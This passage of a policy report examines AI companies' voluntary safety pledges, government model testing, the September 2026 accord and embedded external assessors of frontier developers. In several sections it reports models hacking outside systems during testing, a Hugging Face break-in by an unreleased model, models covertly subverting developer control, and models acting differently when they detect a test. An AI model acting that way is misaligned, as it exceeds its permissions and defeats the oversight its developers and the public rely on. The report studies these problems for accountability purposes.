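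Companies also promised in Seoul to hold back a model that remained too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text has no exception for competitors' actions, but it lets signatories change their "approaches" as the science develops if they explain the changes publicly. Its definition of "approaches" covers the paragraph that contains the promise not to deploy. Anthropic announced its 2026 rewrite and explained it at length, so it can argue that it followed the text.

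### Grades for safety in general

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known scorecard about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, without fixed weights for the indicators. The overall score is an average on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

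| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework by June 2026 | Grade for safety framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 (F) |
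| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 (F) |

These grades measure how safely the experts think a company behaves, which depends only partly on whether it keeps its promises. One indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, which none of the White House or Seoul commitments required. A company could keep every promise it made in 2023 and 2024 and still get a poor grade because it had promised too little.

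Comparisons over time also need care. xAI's score fell from 1.17 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to 0.65 the following summer. Between the two editions, the institute added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, a new expert joined the panel, and, for the first time, xAI did not return the institute's survey. xAI's practices may have worsened, but part of the fall could come from the new indicators or the missing survey response. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor safety from poor disclosure and has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

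*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria require much more than the Seoul text did, so a low score does not show that a company broke its promises.

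The signatories of the Seoul commitments had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They concluded that vague wording makes it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. A company can therefore appear in METR's count without clearly having met this part of the promise.

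### Whether the pledges changed anything

All of these studies rely mainly on what companies disclose, so a company that does careful work in private gets a low score, and one that describes careless work well may get a high one. More importantly, none of the studies compares the signatories with similar companies that made no pledge, so even a perfect score would not show whether a company would have done the same things anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, published their first frameworks in 2023, so the Seoul commitments cannot have caused them.

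The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a crude comparison between companies that signed at Seoul and companies that did not. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign, but both scored higher than Mistral, which did, and Alibaba scored almost the same as Z.ai, another signatory. The grades do not show that signing by itself predicts safer behavior, though nine companies under different legal systems are far too few to show that it has no effect.

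There is better evidence that the pledges spread some practices among companies already inclined to cooperate. Meta published its framework and xAI its draft in February 2025, the month of the deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The Seoul text also repeated the eight White House commitments as "current best practices", which extended them to companies in France, South Korea, China and the Emirates. The pledges then gave lawmakers something to build on. As Stelling and colleagues point out, both the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 now require frameworks, and a dozen companies had already written one. Companies could still adopt much more from each other. The same study found that a company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

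The opposing argument is that pledges give governments a reason to put off legislation. Brandie Nonnecke, then director of a technology policy center at the University of California, Berkeley, made a version of this argument within days of the first White House announcement, telling Tech Brew (2023) that the United States "continues to push forward with voluntary measures" while the European Union was about to pass a comprehensive law. Wang and colleagues add that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

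The White House intended the pledges to lead to binding rules. In July 2023 it described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and in September its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action". President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that autumn, included mandatory requirements. President Trump later rescinded the order, while the pledges formally remained. By July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) was describing a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

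That sequence is consistent with the claim that pledges delayed law, but does not prove it. The European Union passed its AI Act and California passed SB 53 after many of the same companies had signed, so pledges do not prevent legislation. Congress might also have failed to pass a law if no company had promised anything. So far, the only evidence for delay is the order of events and the opinions of critics. The claim that pledges spread good practice is supported at least by the burst of publications around the Seoul deadline. Stronger evidence of delay would be a record of lawmakers saying they opposed a particular bill because companies had already promised to do what it required.

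## The pledges AI companies made to governments in 2026

The Trump administration set up two voluntary arrangements with AI companies in 2026. Under an executive order signed in June, developers can let the government test their most capable models before release. Six companies promised in a September accord to install internal controls, have outsiders check them and report the results to their boards. Neither arrangement carries a penalty, and officials have kept the rules for the government testing private.

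### The June order and its unpublished framework

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to work with AI developers to design a voluntary review process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials.

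A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public release that news reports usually mention. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a draft that Trump abandoned in May had a 90-day window.

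Section 3 does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for new models, so officials cannot use it to stop a release, but they have other powers. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with Anthropic on their security before the company made them available. A developer that declines a voluntary review therefore cannot assume that the government will leave its model alone, which probably makes the review harder to refuse than the order's wording suggests.

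Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department by early May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI worked with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model the same month.

Officials finished the framework by the deadline but did not publish it. The order classifies the cyber benchmarks but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, staff from Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review the text. The White House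 would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, so the list of attendees is the closest thing to a public list of participants. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from anonymous sources. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes the covered models as closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined the last two terms. Officials also reportedly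 told companies to submit models that were as close to launch as possible.

Both choices leave gaps. Open models have so far been less capable than the best American closed ones, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A review just before launch comes too late for dangers that arise during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in in July.

The secrecy drew the most criticism. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called it "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, but that does not explain withholding the procedure, the confidentiality terms or the rules for choosing trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework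 under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether any foreign government could become one. Smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

Officials told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implement the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

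The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the more technical objection that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as one run by MITRE, assess the evaluations, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The federation also wants NIST, the federal standards institute, to publish criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would add cost and time, and the added time could be hard to fit into a window of 30 days or less.

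Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the main weakness of the White House executive order is that developers can decline to take part. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), he called the order "an important step in the right direction" but wanted mandatory review before deployment, with power to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. The order specifically rules out a mandatory system of that kind.

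### The September accord

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg got the idea for the accord while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping in late September, according to reporting by Semafor and Politico cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape it. The companies therefore wrote much of their own pledge, with some help from the government they made it to.

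Executives agreed to the text over lunch at the White House on 29 September. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had joined the White House commitments of 2023.

Trump published the document as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but some press reports, including Duball's, call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both names refer to the same agreement, because the date, the six signatories and the four commitments all match, and reporters connect the same December deadlines to both.

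*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that each company should have. They resemble the layers that large listed companies use to check their accounts: staff who run controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a committee of directors.

The first layer consists of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These controls must address cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents in the preceding months. This layer is broader than the June review, which concerns cyber capabilities and happens shortly before release.

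In the second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Such a team is useful only if managers listen to it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

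In the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working. Companies can choose either, and an evaluator may do much less than a full audit. The accord does not settle what qualifications the outsider needs or how independent they must be. As with an audit against a company's own framework, a good result may mean little if the controls are too weak.

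The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. This could help with the problem that the Times described at OpenAI, because staff whose warnings managers ignore would have another way to reach the directors. The committee would need real authority over the chief executive for this to work, and none of the accord's four layers includes the power to stop a training run or a release.

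The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Stan found no penalties or timeline in the September text. In Seoul in 2024, companies had promised to hold back models whose risks they could not reduce sufficiently. The new accord is more specific than the Seoul pledge about who should check a developer's work, but less specific about what the developer must do if the results are alarming.

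The signatories acknowledge that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but they commit to them whether or not that happens. Nobody has to propose such a law, but lawmakers who want one could start from a structure that six large companies have already accepted.

### The deadlines of 3 December

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead it. The FTC is the agency that might bring a case over a broken pledge, but Duball noticed that Trump did not include it when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI.

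The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a study from the president's science advisers covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

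On 3 December, task force members met the six signatories and agreed on dates. The White House's list of companies includes Musk's SpaceX, whereas the September reports named xAI instead. The commitments below are based on the White House statement, as The Jerusalem Post and Stan reported it.

| Date | What each company should do | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its powers, and whether it also checks the controls |
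| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor can see, when the audit must end and who reads it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | When the controls must be fully in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | What counts as a minimum, and whether it is the same for every company |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance | What happens if the committee does not meet, or finds a failure |

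Companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor may start without criteria to apply. The board committees should meet by the day the standards are due. None of the listed deadlines requires a completed audit, so the directors may have little to review at that point beyond management's own account.

The December wording also differs from that of the September accord, which had an internal team check controls that other people ran and an outsider assess whether those controls worked. Under the December statement, the companies form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". That could give the outsider a broader mandate to examine the models themselves. It could also blur the first two layers, if the same people monitor the models and check the monitoring. The companies' contracts with their auditors will probably settle this, but the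 companies have not promised to publish them.

In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines "binding", citing Semafor, but adds that nobody knows what consequences a company would face for missing one. Since the pledges remain voluntary, "binding" seems to mean only that the companies have agreed to particular dates. The dates still improve on the September text, because outsiders can at least ask on 1 January whether a company has named its auditor.

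### Arguments over self-policing

At the signing, the administration presented cooperation with companies as an alternative to regulation. The vice president praised this approach, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He also argued that models are so complex that they are hard for outsiders to examine, while law enforcement can pursue people who misuse them.

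The difficulty counts against the accord as well as against regulation, because the third layer relies on outsiders examining the same companies. If outsiders can do that well enough for a voluntary audit, they could presumably do it for a mandatory one. Law enforcement is also poorly suited to incidents like those that preceded the accord, in which models got into outside systems during their developers' own tests, with no malicious user involved.

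David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave more qualified support. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the document as a path toward a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The best argument for this view is that six competitors agreed to the same structure within about a week of the first conversation, while Congress remained at an impasse.

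Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks the accord does not change developers' incentives. He told NPR that reducing the risks requires "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". On this view, frontier developers make unsafe decisions because they are racing one another and because the public bears much of the harm. A board committee can receive excellent reports and still conclude that slowing down would mean losing the market to a rival. Supporters could reply that the accord weakens this pressure because all six rivals took on the same obligations at once. That reply would be more convincing if the companies had to meet a common standard or could check one another's compliance.

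Some signatories also treat the accord as incomplete. Zuckerberg and Amodei each called it a start, though Amodei has argued for slowing frontier development and Zuckerberg did not say what should come next. It is still uncertain whether the accord will lead to legislation or replace it. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was "elusive". Neither of Johnson's reasons depends on the companies' promises, so these statements do not show that the accord delayed legislation. The accord does give opponents of a law an alternative to point to, and Johnson took part in the conversation that led to it.

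### The Dumfries House Principles

A separate set of promises came out of Britain in early December. King Charles III had invited AI companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland about two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with British-American relations, drafted ten principles from the talks. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, which had stayed out of the American accord.

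The companies promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control. Other principles concern the environment, fairness and human dignity. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind the companies. An auditor would also struggle to apply them, because almost any model could be called honest by design if its developer tried to make it truthful.

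## How outsiders assess a frontier developer

Two of the six signatories of the September accord, Anthropic and OpenAI, had arranged for embedded assessors before the six agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators with continuing access inside a developer. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six people from METR a place in its offices. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

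In most assessments, the developer and the assessor first agree on what to examine and what the assessor may see. The assessor then settles on criteria, gathers evidence and discusses a draft with the developer. Finally, the assessor publishes what it can, and the developer decides what to change. The table compares the main terms of the five arrangements, drawing on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and the assessors' own accounts.

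| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, and how far AI speeds up its research | "Employee-like" access, including internal tools | Its own reports, with no veto; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of model versions, training and test records, monitoring records | Its own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
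| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | One report, covering released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |
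| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

### Agreeing on scope and access

OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. That is a sensible start, since both escapes at OpenAI in 2026 happened before release. But none of the four scopes covers biological weapons or whether OpenAI followed its own Preparedness Framework. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Dario Amodei had proposed a wider role for embedded evaluators, who would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.

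A narrow scope does no harm if readers know about it, though Desai worries that customers often won't. The label "independent assessment" can also cover very different kinds of work. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". Such work may well make models safer, but it gives outsiders less of a check on the company.

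Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release, which is too late to catch dangers that arise during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two other reasons why such tests are not enough. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by questioning the model. Models can also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently.

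OpenAI gives outside assessors the access it agrees each assessment requires. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in the most detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw written reasoning. They can also read selected alignment tests, safety case documents and many transcripts from past training and testing. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal at least does some harm to OpenAI's reputation.

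Transluce writes that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI presented the program as a way of meeting the White House accord, which does not specify how much an assessor must see. Mowshowitz thinks the program plausibly satisfies the accord but falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

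### Criteria and evidence

Auditors can check a company's accounts against accounting rules, but assessors of frontier developers have no equivalent. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Assessors can instead test specific claims. Apollo will examine four about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward them for subverting their developers' control, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A single clear case would refute the third claim, which makes it far easier to check than a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Nobody has agreed on what OpenAI should do if one of the claims turns out to be false.

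An assessor can also examine the developer's own argument. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the evidence inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation suggested that the model could not do the work. A simple pass or fail would not have shown that METR accepted the conclusion but found the argument for it weak.

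Reviewers who work from documents depend on what the developer gives them. For an earlier review, Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Even with this much material, reviewers can only ask about things they have some reason to suspect exist.

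METR had more to work with in the autumn, when it investigated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks. The staff interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

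Both figures are very uncertain. METR's main measurement, which used Anthropic's version of a general capability index, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other methods of analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Anthropic's threshold for automated research also refers to a doubling. METR did not measure exactly the same thing, but its range extends well above and below two. Even with a numerical threshold and unusually good access, the evidence may not show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

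Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects readers from an employee's honest mistake, but it also gives OpenAI influence over testimony that might embarrass it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

### Drafts, redactions and follow-up

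Developers normally see a report before the public does. When METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed little risk of sabotage, both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions. This process lets both sides correct errors, but it also lets the developer press for gentler wording. To address this, METR published both its original review of the February Risk Report and an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned changes. It listed the differences and advised people to read the original.

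Assessors have gained stronger publication rights in the past year. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) reproduced clauses from its contracts with outside testers. The testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and the contract terms were confidential. OpenAI said this was to protect confidential information and make sure the reports were accurate. Under the new pilots, Transluce has editorial control of its report, and OpenAI has agreed not to request redactions from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the limits of its work "essential".

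One severe restriction is that Transluce still cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though an unreleased model carried out the Hugging Face break-in. Its full findings on those models go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear disputes about access and redactions. It is independent of OpenAI's managers, but the public will have to trust it to act on anything alarming.

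METR has more freedom at Anthropic. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. After the autumn investigation, METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning.

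Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It has also argued that some safety information would help malicious users, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. The concern about accelerating other developers is partly about safety, because a public account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help less careful companies do the same. But such an account would also help competitors commercially, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety or commercial concerns led to a particular redaction.

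An assessor who has read a developer's private material can correct a misleading public impression, even if much of that material stays redacted. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. The public statement matched that estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close to two it was. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

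Outside assessments do not always need extensive redactions. In early 2026, METR studied the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gave the companies private reports and then asked them to approve what it would disclose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

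Developers can mostly decide how to respond to the findings. OpenAI set a useful precedent with its open-weight model gpt-oss. Outsiders reviewed the company's method of estimating the worst misuse, and OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. Transluce can take a dispute as far as the board committee, but the terms it describes don't give it the power to stop a training run or a release.

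### Levels of assurance

Since the arrangements differ so much, readers need a way to tell how much confidence a given audit deserves. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier developers. The lowest level, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The next two require progressively stronger evidence. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

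An audit near the bottom of the scale might establish that a model had the safeguards its developer described when the audit took place, assuming the developer's records were complete and genuine. To reach the top of the scale, where that assumption is no longer needed, the auditor would need evidence the developer could not have selected or altered, such as records the auditor collected itself, and it would have to keep collecting them. The levels describe confidence in the findings, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could establish with very high assurance that a developer was careless.

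OpenAI's pilots seem to belong toward the lower end of the scale. Transluce has six weeks and Apollo four months, and OpenAI chooses much of what they see. METR's access to Anthropic is meant to be ongoing, which is closer to continuous verification. But METR uses equipment and data that Anthropic provides, and a deliberate attempt to hide something from METR might succeed.

### Who may call themselves an auditor

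The accord sets no rules for assessors. Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, points out that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One company might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is judging. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work starts, and a separate reviewer to check the quality of each assessment.

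Qualifications may be the most difficult of these, because the job requires two kinds of expertise that few people combine. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers might use them, while professional auditors know how to test whether a company's controls and records are sound. Desai argues that neither background is enough to assess every aspect of an AI system. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that access is of limited use unless evaluators have the right expertise and others can repeat their tests.

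Another auditor, Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, makes the commercial case for rules in a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Schellman and A-LIGN both sell audits, and rules that favored established audit firms would bring them business. Such rules could also exclude the small nonprofits that have done much of the technical work on frontier models so far. The auditors' objections are still sound, because a developer has an obvious reason to prefer a lenient assessor to a demanding one.

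Money is the most familiar threat to independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its autumn investigation, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Transluce has also declined payment, although OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and workspace. In 2025, OpenAI said that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Paying assessors regardless of their results removes the direct incentive to report favorable ones, but an assessor who hopes to be hired again may still hesitate to be harsh. Experiments on auditors in other industries suggest this worry is justified.

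Anthropic is paying one of its other evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on a single client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in finding that the models are safe.

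Other conflicts are less direct. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before making it an assessor, but Goodfire turned the idea down. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods", which could help in such cases. Elon Musk has suggested that leading developers test one another's models. They have the expertise, but each would be judging a direct competitor and learning about its technology.

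Gyges thinks METR is not independent enough. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can end its access at will. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for a public authority, and a bank cannot dismiss them.

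Social ties have evidently not kept METR from criticizing Anthropic in public. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May 2026 and, after Gyges's criticism in September, reported that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence from its latest study. The objection about access is harder to answer, because METR can continue this work only as long as Anthropic gives it access.

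## What existing AI certificates attest

Certifiers, unlike embedded assessors, work from published standards. Several frontier developers already hold a certificate under one such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages AI. A newer scheme, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. Both certificates can help a business choose a supplier, but neither is good evidence that a frontier model lacks dangerous capabilities.

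### ISO/IEC 42001 and the company behind the model

ISO and its counterpart for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. According to Anda Bologa of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, the standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The company itself decides how much risk it will accept.

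A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which must itself follow certain standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of all management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff needed specific competence criteria because the market was new. Accreditation bodies can also use ISO/IEC 42006 when deciding whether to recognize a certifier, according to iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

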